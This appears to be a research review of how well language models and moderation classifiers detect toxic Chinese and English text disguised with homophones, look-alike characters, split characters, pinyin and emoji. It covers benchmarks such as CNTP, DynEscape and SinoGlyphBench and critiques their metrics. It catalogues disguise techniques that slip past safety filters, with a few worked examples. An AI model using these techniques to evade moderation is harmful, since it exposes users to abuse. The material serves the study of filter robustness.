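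The written versions suggest the same thing. The model produced whole words such as "the" in one token, even after an example in the prompt had spelled out the clean text one character at a time. If it had been following a rule such as "skip every second character", it would more naturally have copied the text letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model recovers individual words without writing them out, and that writing out the problem mainly helps it understand the whole.

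How the silent recovery works is much less certain. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, and Zhuo and colleagues show heads in Qwen3-14B that put most of their attention on the real characters and little on the noise. But they observed these heads in the test with three invisible characters after each visible one, where the model solved only 0.3% of the problems, so filtering out the noise this way was clearly not enough to understand the text. They also found that the model's internal vectors for clean and noisy text grew less alike as the text got longer, whereas a fixed rule for removing noise should work equally well at any length.

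Qwen3-30B also failed on some noisy problems because it did not try to remove the meaningless characters, though it could often do so. Its score rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when the prompt included an instruction to remove them first, and it reached 78.8% with one worked example as well as the noisy problem.

### Why a toxicity label is easier to lose

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this robustness could help filters catch disguised text, but warn that it isn't enough by itself. They did not test toxicity detection. Yang and colleagues did, and their models missed toxic text with only about 28% of its characters altered. Because neither group tested both toxicity detection and maths, the explanation below for the difference is an inference.

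A maths problem contains many words that don't affect the answer. In the test problem "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber," a model that mistakes "robe" for "robot" can still work out that the total is three, but not if it misreads "half that much." Qwen3-30B's written versions contained errors or omissions in 44.9% of its answers to the problems with invisible characters, yet 28% of those answers were correct. It also helped that Zhuo and colleagues altered only words made of letters in the shuffled and misspelled problems, leaving any digits intact.

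One word can decide the label of a short insult, and datasets such as CNTP disguise that word. One of Yang and colleagues' sentences mocks a conceited man while saying that he talks fluently. After they respelled the insult with look-alike characters, GPT-4o interpreted most of the sentence correctly but missed the insult, so it took the sentence as praise for his speaking.

Context often identifies a damaged word, but it is less useful for separating insults from compliments. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) examined English words that become indistinguishable when their inner letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in a large collection of British texts have this problem. The researchers blanked out such words in 2.6 million sentences, and BERT scored the correct word above the alternatives 96.6% of the time.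 But "form" and "from" rarely fit the same sentence, whereas "He's a real ___" can end in praise or abuse, and the surrounding words may not show which.

Homophones are harder still when the substitute fits the sentence. In Chinese, "mid-term exam" (期中考试) and "end-of-term exam" (期终考试) sound identical, and a student could write either, so the context gives no sign that a word was replaced. Invisible characters after every letter, by contrast, affect the whole text, which makes it easy for a model to detect that something is wrong.

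The instructions differ too. A maths problem always requires a number, so a model that can't read it has to keep trying or guess. Yang and colleagues' prompt let models answer "benign" when they couldn't decipher a sentence, and did not instruct them to write out the cleaned text first. Maths answers leave more room for writing out the cleaned text, which Qwen3-30B usually did.

### Judging the message

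A model that has recovered every word can still give the wrong label. In *Profanity as a cue* (2026), Ye, Song and colleagues tested how far classifiers treat swearing as a sign of hate. They sorted texts by whether they were hateful or harmless and whether they contained profanity. A complaint about a late train that includes a swear word is harmless by their definition, since it attacks no group. They tested Perspective, four general language models and Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model. The table shows how much of each kind of text in REACT, a multilingual collection of comments, the classifiers flagged when the prompt contained no examples.

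| Classifier | Hateful, with profanity | Hateful, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 57% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 77% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80% | 58% | 23% | 3% |

When text contained profanity, every classifier caught more of the hate but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless text. However, comments with and without profanity differ in other ways, and the profane hate may be more blatant. Some of the false flags also reflect real ambiguity, because human annotators agreed with one another on only 86% of the harmless profane texts, compared with at least 92% of the other kinds.

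To isolate the effect of profanity, Ye, Song and colleagues edited sentences from HateCheck. Adding a swear word to the end of harmless sentences greatly increased false flags, especially in larger models. Replacing the profanity in hateful sentences with a blank reduced detection in every model. This result is harder to interpret because the edit sometimes removed part of the hateful meaning.

They then replaced the swear word with a tag that marked it only as profanity. Detection fell much less than with a blank, and Qwen3 8B improved slightly, so the models evidently didn't need the exact word. The study did not test disguised text, but a model that recognizes a respelled word only as some kind of swear word may still be able to flag the message. It could also flag a harmless pun that it misclassifies as hidden profanity.

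Specialized training did not reliably remove the shortcut. Llama Guard 3 withstood the HateCheck edits best, but on REACT it flagged 23% of the harmless profane comments, and no other model in the table flagged more. Adding labelled examples to the prompt had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 detected 84% of hate without profanity, up from 57%, but it also flagged 18% of harmless profanity, up from 8%. Qwen3 14B improved on both measures, detecting 80% instead of 74% and wrongly flagging 12% instead of 23%.

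Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a classifier that produce the toxic label. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two small models with 144 attention heads each, separately on Jigsaw's collection of human comments and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then switched off one head at a time. In RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw, switching off one head cut accuracy on a half-toxic test set from 79.9% to 68.3%. In the models trained on ToxiGen, switching off any one head cut accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

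The important head in the Jigsaw model mainly detects toxicity. Switching off this head and one other lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the test texts were toxic, and by 36.9 points when 90% were. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that Jigsaw's labels are easier to predict from individual words, while ToxiGen's subtler statements require the model to combine more evidence. If so, hiding one word should harm the Jigsaw classifier more than the ToxiGen one, but the researchers did not test disguised spellings.

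They tested word substitutions instead, using a program with access to the model's internals. Small changes could make the model miss toxic text or flag harmless text. In one harmless sentence about absurdities in the American immigration system, changing "USA" to "us" made the model label it toxic. Among the texts that fooled the Jigsaw-trained RoBERTa, switching off the important head raised accuracy from almost zero to about 70%. But the program fooled the model on 2,415 texts, and the test pool held only 583 toxic ones, so at least three quarters of the fooled texts must have been harmless ones that the model had wrongly flagged. A weaker toxicity detector would flag fewer of these, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that switching off the head repaired the model.

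Accuracy on ordinary comments is an equally misleading measure of the side effects of turning off two heads. It fell only from 94.5% to 93.9%, but 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 92.1%. After the repair, the model could therefore miss many more toxic comments with little change in accuracy.

In Llama Guard 2, a moderation model with eight billion parameters, the heads that mattered most for ordinary ToxiGen texts were in layers 7 to 14. The heads that the word substitutions exploited most were near the input, with four of the top five in the first two layers. Busigin and Pinter found that models such as Llama2-7B begin assembling words at about this depth. The attacks may therefore disrupt how the model recovers words before its later layers classify the message, but no one has yet tested this.

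## How far detection falls in Chinese and English

CNTP, by Yang and colleagues, gives the most direct measure of how far detection falls in Chinese. They asked nine language models to label the same toxic sentences in plain form and in eight disguises, so a change in the detection rate comes from the disguise and not from the subject. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. The table gives detection rates with a Chinese prompt.

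| Model | Plain text | Average of eight disguises | Traditional script | Pinyin initials | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 72.6% | 93.7% | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 67.0% | 94.2% | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 59.5% | 82.4% | 41.7% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 72.5% | 60.0% | 81.3% | 47.9% | 45.9% |
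| GLM-4-Air | 89.5% | 73.7% | 93.1% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 79.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6% | 78.9% | 91.1% | 69.2% | 60.7% |

GPT-4o-mini missed about one in seven undisguised toxic sentences, but more than half of the ones disguised with homophones. The rate for each disguise comes from about 2,500 sentences, so sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

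The six models from Chinese developers had no general advantage over OpenAI's three. Detection fell least for Qwen-turbo, but DeepSeek-V3 had one of the largest drops. Reasoning before answering did not prevent a drop for o3-mini, which caught more plain toxic text than any other model but whose detection fell 22 points on average when the text was disguised.

The results show little sign that CNTP is unusually hard for GPT-4o-mini, even though that model also picked the words to disguise. With homophones, detection fell by 41 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 44 for DeepSeek-V3, which had no part in choosing the words.

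### Which disguises do the damage

Averaging over the nine models shows how much the kind of disguise matters.

| Text | Average detection rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional script | 89.7% | 81.3% to 94.9% |
| Plain | 86.2% | 72.5% to 91.8% |
| Full pinyin | 79.4% | 60.0% to 94.0% |
| Shuffling | 77.5% | 63.8% to 89.9% |
| Emoji | 73.6% | 58.4% to 90.2% |
| Splitting into parts | 69.4% | 56.0% to 83.0% |
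| Visually similar character | 69.3% | 59.6% to 85.9% |
| Pinyin initials | 56.5% | 41.7% to 79.1% |
| Homophone | 51.3% | 39.0% to 68.1% |

Models sometimes miss more of the disguises that people find easier to read. Native speakers rated homophones nearly as readable as full pinyin, at 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, but the models caught only 51% of homophones, compared with 79% of full pinyin. Split characters were among the least readable disguises, at 3.5, yet the models caught 69% of them.

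One homophone sentence calls a man the 韩箭 of twenty-first-century China. The term literally means "Korean rocket" but sounds like the word for "traitor", and GPT-4o did not flag the sentence as toxic. In another sentence, two emoji stand for an insult, but GPT-4o interpreted them as patience and joy.

Full pinyin reduced detection only slightly on average, but the effect varied by model. GPT-4o and Qwen-turbo caught more toxic sentences in full pinyin than in plain text, while detection fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B.

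Seven of the nine models also detected more toxic text in traditional script than in plain text, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by almost nine points. The words mean the same in either script, so the sentences had not become more insulting. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content. If an out-of-place character can by itself make models more likely to label a sentence toxic, some of the detections in the other rows may have the same cause, and models would also flag harmless sentences with altered characters. CNTP contains no disguised harmless sentences, so it can't show whether they do.

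### Prompt language and wording

All nine models detected disguised text less often when Yang and colleagues wrote the prompt in English. The average detection rate fell from 86% to 81% on plain text and from 71% to 58% on disguised text. GPT-4o's rate on plain text dropped by only four points, but its rate on homophones more than halved, to 20.9%. GPT-4o-mini did equally well on plain text with either prompt, but 12 points worse on disguised text with the English one. Yang and colleagues conclude that models detect harmful text better when the prompt is in the same language as the text.

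They also tried a shorter prompt and a more detailed one on three of the models. The table shows detection rates averaged over the eight disguises.

| Model | Chinese: main | Chinese: short | Chinese: detailed | English: main | English: short | English: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 57% | 40% | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen-turbo | 86% | 45% | 62% | 69% | 65% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 69% | 53% | 60% | 61% | 42% |

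Qwen-turbo, the most robust model in the main test, lost almost half its detections with a shorter Chinese prompt. Its lead therefore depended on the prompt's wording, and with the short prompt it would have ranked below both other models.

The short prompt omits both the description of what counts as toxic and the instruction to treat unclear text as benign. It did not raise detection overall. Removing the instruction may still have helped a little, since losing the description could have offset any gain.

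The detailed prompt adds eight labelled examples, none of them disguised. One labels the sentence "This person speaks too aggressively, really annoying" as harmless. With this prompt in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini caught 69% of toxic sentences in traditional script, down from 94%. The model has almost no trouble reading traditional script, so the examples probably raised its threshold for calling a sentence toxic rather than made it worse at reading.

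Yang and colleagues take the lower rates as support for their main prompt. But they ran this comparison only on toxic sentences, so a prompt that made a model flag everything would have had the highest detection rate. Without a false-positive rate for each prompt, a higher detection rate may mean that the model was better at telling toxic text from harmless text, or only that it flagged more text of both kinds.

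### CNTP's F1 scores do not fit its other results

The paper also reports an F1 score for each model, which should take false flags into account. It gives GPT-4o-mini a score of 0.60, but the model's other published results imply a much higher one.

Of the 2,533 plain toxic sentences, GPT-4o-mini caught 85.51%, or about 2,166, and missed 367. The paper gives its false-positive rate as 2.71%, which is 73 of the 2,696 benign sentences. This rate appears in a separate experiment on adding examples to the prompt, but the baseline there has exactly the same detection rates on three disguises as the main test, so the set-up was evidently the same. Then

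F1 = 2 × 2,166 / (2 × 2,166 + 73 + 367) = 0.91.

The model would have had to flag about 94% of the benign sentences for F1 to be 0.60 at this detection rate. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 have the same discrepancy, since its published rates imply an F1 of 0.90 but the paper prints 0.59.

The printed F1 scores rise and fall almost exactly with detection of *plain* text. Qwen-turbo scores 0.64 with both prompts, although its detection rate on disguised text was 16 points lower with the English one. Calculating F1 from detection of disguised text does not consistently reproduce the printed scores. GPT-4o-mini's average rate over the eight disguises gives 0.79, which is still too high. Its rate on homophones alone gives the printed 0.60, but the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives 0.55, which does not match.

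Yang and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the benchmark's F1 scores don't show how well the models handle disguise, and the detection rates are the results to use. The only false-positive rates published with them are 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.2% for DeepSeek-V3, both on plain benign text.

### Smaller losses on an earlier Chinese test

A year before CNTP, Xiao and colleagues reported much smaller drops in detection on ToxiCloakCN. Both datasets take their sentences from ToxiCN, a collection of Chinese social media posts, but Xiao and colleagues deliberately made the inoffensive half hard to classify. They chose 2,293 offensive sentences that contained swearwords and 2,289 inoffensive ones, preferably with swearwords too. They then disguised both halves with homophones and emoji.

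They prompted GPT-4o without training it further and fine-tuned three smaller language models on COLD, a Chinese collection of offensive and inoffensive text without added disguises. They also tested COLDetector, a BERT classifier trained on COLD. The table gives macro-F1 scores, using a Chinese prompt for the four language models.

| Model | Plain text | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
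| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |

Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced test, so GPT-4o started only 0.3 above chance. Homophones lowered its score by 0.07, nearly a quarter of that margin, so the fall is more serious than it looks next to CNTP's losses.

Macro-F1 can also hide a large fall in detection. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of the offensive sentences and wrongly flag 30% of the others, many because they contain a swearword. Disguising the swearwords makes the insults harder to detect, but it also prevents some of the false flags. If detection falls to 60% and false flags fall to 14%, macro-F1 goes from 0.80 to 0.73, almost the same change as GPT-4o's. A fall in detection from 80% to 73%, with false flags rising from 20% to 27%, would produce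 the same two scores. The published scores don't show which of these is closer to what happened.

The choice of benign sentences probably also explains the low starting scores. GPT-4o-mini's published rates on CNTP imply a macro-F1 of about 0.91 on plain text from the same source, compared with 0.80 for the larger GPT-4o here, though this comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements over labels, since ToxiCN's annotators agreed well but far from perfectly on what was offensive.

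ToxiCloakCN strengthens the evidence that models do better with a Chinese prompt. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was lower with an English prompt on plain text (0.764), homophones (0.709) and especially emoji (0.621), and the three fine-tuned models also did worse with English prompts on every kind of text. Because macro-F1 penalizes false flags as well as misses, the advantage of a Chinese prompt can't come merely from flagging more text.

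One row of the results doesn't make sense. Xiao and colleagues report that a list of offensive words scored 0.300 on plain text and 0.003 on homophones. A list that matched nothing would label every sentence inoffensive, which would be correct for about half of them and give a macro-F1 of about 0.33. To score 0.003, a list would have to mislabel nearly every sentence. A word list certainly fails when the words change, but we can't tell from this score how badly.

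The paper also sorts the errors by whether the text concerns race, gender, sexuality or region. All the models made more errors on disguised text in every category, but the three fine-tuned models made only slightly more on insults about people's home regions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that COLD has few such insults, so the models were already bad at recognizing them in plain text. A small increase in errors on disguised text can therefore mean that a model already did poorly on plain text.

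Disguise does not explain every miss, either. GPT-4o failed to flag one sentence that used the name of a chocolate egg as a slur for overweight women. The slur was spelled normally, and Xiao and colleagues' program had changed only a harmless character elsewhere in the sentence. GPT-4o interpreted the sentence as being about a toy, and it might well have made the same mistake with the original sentence.

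The smaller models in ToxiCloakCN were not trained on homophones. Wu, Ji and colleagues later built a large homophone dataset, HED-COLD. Their paper, *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, reports better results than earlier methods.

### Disguises that people wrote themselves

Guo and colleagues tested seven models on the RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN. They defined offensiveness and said in the prompt that the text might contain homophones. The table shows the results with a prompt that didn't ask for pinyin or written reasoning, although o3-mini and QwQ-32B reason before they answer anyway.

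| Model | Offensive comments caught | Inoffensive comments flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 2.4% | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.2% | 6.4% | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 8.4% | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% | 14.8% | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.8% | 15.2% | 0.662 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.2% | 13.6% | 0.670 |
| o3-mini | 54.4% | 7.6% | 0.672 |

GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments but flagged only 6 of the 250 benign ones, which also contain puns and respellings. Unusual spelling alone therefore rarely triggered a false flag. This is better evidence than CNTP offers, but with only 250 offensive comments, GPT-4o's detection rate could easily be six points higher or lower on another similar set.

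Most of the models that caught more toxic comments also flagged more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught 15 percentage points more than GPT-4o and made over six times as many false flags. But a greater tendency to flag comments doesn't explain every difference, since o3-mini caught slightly more than Qwen2.5-32B and made about half as many false flags.

F1 is a poor way to compare the models. On a test where half the comments are offensive, a program that flagged every comment would have an F1 of 0.667, only 0.005 below the best model here. Yet it would be much less useful than o3-mini, because it would flag every harmless comment, while o3-mini flags fewer than one in ten of them.

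Guo and colleagues give results by category for the Qwen models. Comments in which one Chinese character replaces another were the hardest to classify, with F1 ranging from 0.44 to 0.59, below the 0.65 that flagging all of them would have scored. Where users had replaced characters with Latin letters, F1 was between 0.83 and 0.89, above the 0.73 for flagging everything. The samples with digits or a mixture contain only 13 and 18 offensive comments, too few to conclude much.

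The good results on Latin letters seem to contradict CNTP, where pinyin initials were the second most damaging disguise. The results probably differ because people mostly use abbreviations their readers already know, and these appear in language models' training data. CNTP's program abbreviates any word it is given, including words that nobody shortens that way. Guo and colleagues' category is also broader, since it includes full pinyin and looser spellings as well as initials.

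How much these disguises reduce detection is unknown, because nobody has labelled plain versions of the comments and run the models on them. A model that catches 44% of the disguised comments might have caught 95% of the plain versions, or 70%. The comments may also be harder to detect than the average disguised insult, because the researchers could collect only publicly visible comments, not those RedNote's moderation had already removed.

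### English detectors

In December 2024, Kang and colleagues tested nine English detectors on DynEscape texts in both plain and disguised form. The detectors included commercial services from Google and OpenAI, general language models, and small open classifiers. All nine were less accurate on the disguised texts, by 10 to 45 percentage points. A 2026 paper by Kang and colleagues repeats seven of the nine results and adds GPT-4o-mini, shown in the last row below.

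| Detector | Plain text | Disguised text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87.4% | 64.7% | 22.6 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 83.6% | 62.5% | 21.0 |
| ChatGPT | 82.6% | 61.2% | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.5 |
| Detoxify, original | 89.5% | 62.8% | 26.7 |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87.1% | 63.9% | 23.2 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 85.8% | 57.9% | 27.9 |
| ToxRoBERTa | 82.8% | 54.7% | 28.2 |
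| ToxBERT | 72.1% | 61.7% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.8% | 69.5% | 16.3 |

The 2026 paper gives the losses as 14.4% to 35.8% of each detector's accuracy on plain text. Perspective, for example, lost 22.6 points, which is 25.9% of its original 87.4%. Paradetox, one of two open classifiers that the paper adds, had the 35.8% loss and classified about 56% of the disguised texts correctly. The range excludes Llama 3's relative loss of 52% because the paper's main comparison leaves out ChatGPT and Llama 3.

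Half the texts are toxic, so a detector that gave every text the same label would be right 50% of the time. ToxBERT's small loss is less impressive against that baseline, because it scored only 22 points higher on plain text, and disguise removed nearly half of that advantage.

Llama 3 scored below 50% on all seven kinds of disguise that alter words, although a detector that couldn't read the texts would do no worse than chance. This is probably because Kang and colleagues kept only texts that had fooled detectors such as Llama 3, which lowers the model's score on the test. Perspective played a smaller part in building the test, since its scores helped decide which words to disguise.

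Selection also inflates the other detectors' losses, to the extent that they struggle with the same texts. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 80.1% of the sentences in NoisyHate, where the altered spellings come from real users and nobody selected them for fooling a detector. Kang and colleagues attribute this better result to NoisyHate's milder changes. But the sentences themselves also differ, and the paper doesn't report a score for their plain versions, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point difference comes from the spelling.

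Much of ChatGPT's average loss of about 21 points comes from disguises that add words or claims to expertise and leave the spelling unchanged. On the six kinds of disguise that change the characters in a word, it lost about 14 points, and only ToxBERT lost less among the nine original detectors. OpenAI's moderation service showed the opposite pattern, losing about 25 points on those six kinds and much less on the added text.

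Detectors also differ in which spellings they can handle. Look-alike characters lowered detection by 38 points for the original Detoxify but by only 10 for the multilingual version. It may have learned more about unusual characters from its training in several languages, although Kang and colleagues did not test this.

Accuracy also hides which kind of error a detector makes, since it falls whether the detector misses a toxic text or flags a harmless one. On a half-toxic test,

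accuracy = (detection rate + 100% − false-positive rate) / 2.

Perspective's 64.7% could mean that it caught about 30% of toxic texts and flagged almost no harmless ones, or that it caught 80% and flagged half the harmless ones. These two cases would create very different problems for a moderator.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked against each other

The tests differ in too many ways for these results to show that one language, or one kind of disguise, is harder than another.

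| Dataset | Toxic text | Benign text | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTP | Plain and disguised by rule | Plain only | Detection rate |
| ToxiCloakCN | Plain and disguised by rule, all with swearwords | Plain and disguised by rule, many with swearwords | Macro-F1 |
| PCR-ToxiCN | Disguised by users, no plain version | Respelled by users, no plain version | Detection and false-positive rates, F1 |
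| DynEscape | Plain and disguised by rule, selected for fooling detectors | Plain and disguised by rule, selected in the same way | Accuracy |

GPT-4o appears in all three Chinese tests. It caught 49.0% of CNTP's homophone sentences, which were disguised by a program, and 43.6% of the offensive comments in PCR-ToxiCN, which were disguised by people. This gap doesn't show whether people's disguises are harder to detect, because Guo and colleagues used their own prompt for PCR-ToxiCN and mixed several kinds of replacement. Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect than the five-point gap. When CNTP's prompt was translated into English, GPT-4o caught only 20.9% of the homophone sentences.

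GPT-4o-mini, also tested in both languages, lost an average of 18.6 points on CNTP and 16.3 on DynEscape, but these points measure different things. The CNTP figure is the drop in the percentage of toxic text detected, while the DynEscape figure is the drop in accuracy. On DynEscape, a classifier with a steady false-positive rate would have to miss two more of every hundred toxic texts to lose one point of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's 16.3-point loss could therefore mean that detection fell by 33 points, or that it fell by less and false flags increased. Even a converted figure would not show that English disguises are harder to detect than Chinese ones, because the DynEscape texts were selected for their difficulty.

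The definitions also differ. Yang and colleagues told models to label ordinary criticism and anything unclear as benign. Guo and colleagues asked about personal attacks and extreme vulgarity, among other things, and Xiao and colleagues asked only whether a text was offensive. A model could correctly label a crude joke that attacks nobody as benign in the first test and offensive in the other two.

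Comparisons within one test are safer, because the texts and instructions stay the same. They support the findings that homophones harm detection in CNTP more than traditional script does and that all the tested English detectors lose accuracy on DynEscape. Newer datasets, such as SinoGlyphBench from September 2026, add more kinds of disguise. But none of the four main results here reports both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, before and after disguise, on the same texts, which is necessary to separate missed insults from false alarms.

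## Paired tests that separate disguise from ordinary error

A model that misses a disguised insult might also have missed it in plain spelling. To separate these ordinary errors from those caused by the disguise, researchers have to give the model the same text with and without the disguise and compare its answers.

Comparing the two average scores isn't enough, because answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that alters test questions without changing their meaning. One kind of edit barely changed any model's average accuracy, although about fifty of each model's answers changed. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of nonsense words in front of exam questions. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on one set of science questions fell by only 3 points overall, but by 53 points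 on the worst-affected tenth.

### Four outcomes for each pair

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort the paired answers of image classifiers into five outcomes. A toxic-or-benign label allows only four, because there is just one wrong answer. Suppose classifier A from the first section, which catches 80% of plain toxic texts and flags 10% of plain benign ones, labels the same 200 texts again after someone disguises them:

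| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 toxic texts | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 benign texts | 84 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

These counts give the measures used in paired tests:

| Measure | Plain | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts missed | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Benign texts flagged | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75.5% | −9.5 points |

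The classifier misses 35 disguised toxic texts, 15 of which it also missed in plain form. Of its 170 correct decisions on plain text, 144 (85%) are still correct when the text is disguised. This share reflects every correct decision that was lost, while the change in accuracy offsets those losses with the seven decisions that became correct.

### What SinoGlyphBench changes

SinoGlyphBench applies this method to Chinese. Wang and colleagues took 980 texts from three existing datasets, including CNTP and PCR-ToxiCN, and gave each one of four labels:

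- **Hostile** text attacks or demeans a social group.
- **Abusive** text insults, threatens or harasses without targeting a group.
- **Benign** text includes ordinary remarks, quotations and criticism of offensive language.
- **Context-dependent** text is too unclear to label without more information.

Annotators also marked the words that decide each label. The researchers then disguised only those words, only the background, or both. In the invented sentence 她人很好 ("She's a very nice person"), the decisive word is 好 ("nice"), which splits into 女子. The three versions would be:

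| Part disguised | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisive word | 她人很女子 |
| Background | 女也人很好 |
| Both | 女也人很女子 |

Half the disguises split characters into Chinese parts like this, and half use look-alike symbols from other scripts. Models received each version as ordinary text or, if they accept images, as a picture of the text. They had to transcribe what they saw, write out the intended message, briefly explain its meaning and choose a label.

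Disguising the decisive words might lower accuracy more than disguising the background because it changes more characters. Wang and colleagues therefore selected a stricter set of 157 texts in which the decisive words and the background have the same number of alterable characters. A separate adjustment for the share of characters altered reduced the accuracy difference between the two conditions only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

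### More misses and more false flags

The twelve models produced 176,916 pairs of answers. To calculate error rates, Wang and colleagues counted hostile and abusive texts as harmful and the other two kinds as harmless. With disguise, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points (95% range 4.9 to 7.3), and the share of harmless texts they flagged rose by 4.7 points (3.4 to 6.1). The ranges allow for chance in the choice of texts. Of the decisions that were correct on the original texts, 75.7% stayed correct on the disguised versions.

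| Part disguised | Fall in accuracy | Rise in false flags | Correct decisions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 4.4 points | 5.1 points | 77.3% |
| Background | 2.1 points | 4.8 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | about 4 points | 68.3% |

The last false-flag figure is inferred from the overall average. Misses followed a different pattern, rising by 12.5 points when both parts were disguised, which implies an average rise of only about 3 points for the other two conditions. A model can apparently often work out a disguised insult from intact background, but it has much more difficulty when the background is disguised too.

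False flags rose by nearly the same amount whichever part was disguised. The unusual characters may themselves make models more likely to flag a text, as the results for traditional script in CNTP also suggested. Alternatively, the disguise may hide words showing that a remark is a quotation or a joke. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, no one had tuned these models on disguised examples, so fine-tuning is not the only cause of over-flagging. GPT-4o flagged very few of the harmless RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN, but without plain versions to compare, we can't tell whether respelling raised the number.

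A small Russian-language model that screens requests to chatbots shows a larger difference. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the model flagged 1.6% of clean harmless requests (69 of 4,234) but 13.9% of altered harmless requests (500 of 3,599), even though its training data included disguised text.

The rise in false flags affects only harmless posts that contain altered characters, so its effect on a whole platform depends on how many people write that way.

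### Half the original decisions were already wrong

The results by correct label show how much ordinary error SinoGlyphBench contains:

| Correct label | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, disguised | Correct decisions that survived | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 51.2% | 46.2% | 73.6% | Misses, +5.6 points |
| Abusive | 29.6% | 25.9% | 65.0% | Misses, +7.5 points |
| Benign | 89.4% | 78.3% | 83.3% | False flags, +5.6 points |
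| Context-dependent | 5.9% | 10.1% | 26.7% | False flags, +3.2 points |

Weighted by the number of pairs, average accuracy across these rows is about 50% on the originals and 45% on the disguised versions. Combined with the survival share, these figures imply that about 12% of all decisions changed from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. The five-point fall in accuracy reflects only the difference between these two shares.

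A model can lose a correct decision without making a moderation error. If it changes its label from "hostile", which was correct, to "abusive", it still identifies the text as harmful. Accuracy on benign texts fell by 11.1 points, while false flags on them rose by only 5.6 points. Most of the remaining loss must come from models choosing "context-dependent", a label that a platform could treat as a reason to leave the post up or ask a moderator.

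Wang and colleagues publish the changes in misses and false flags but not the rates. In their table, models labelled 89.4% of the original benign texts correctly, so they flagged at most 10.6% of them, and at most 16.2% after disguise. The true rates could be much lower if many of the errors were "context-dependent" answers.

### Large differences between models

The next table covers the stricter set of 157 texts, in which both the decisive words and the background are disguised. Each figure is the share of a model's originally correct decisions that stayed correct. The warning in the fourth column was that the text might be deliberately disguised.

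| Model | Split characters | Look-alike symbols | Look-alikes, with warning | Look-alikes, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 78.0% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
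| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1% | 68.8% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 64.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% | 72.8% |
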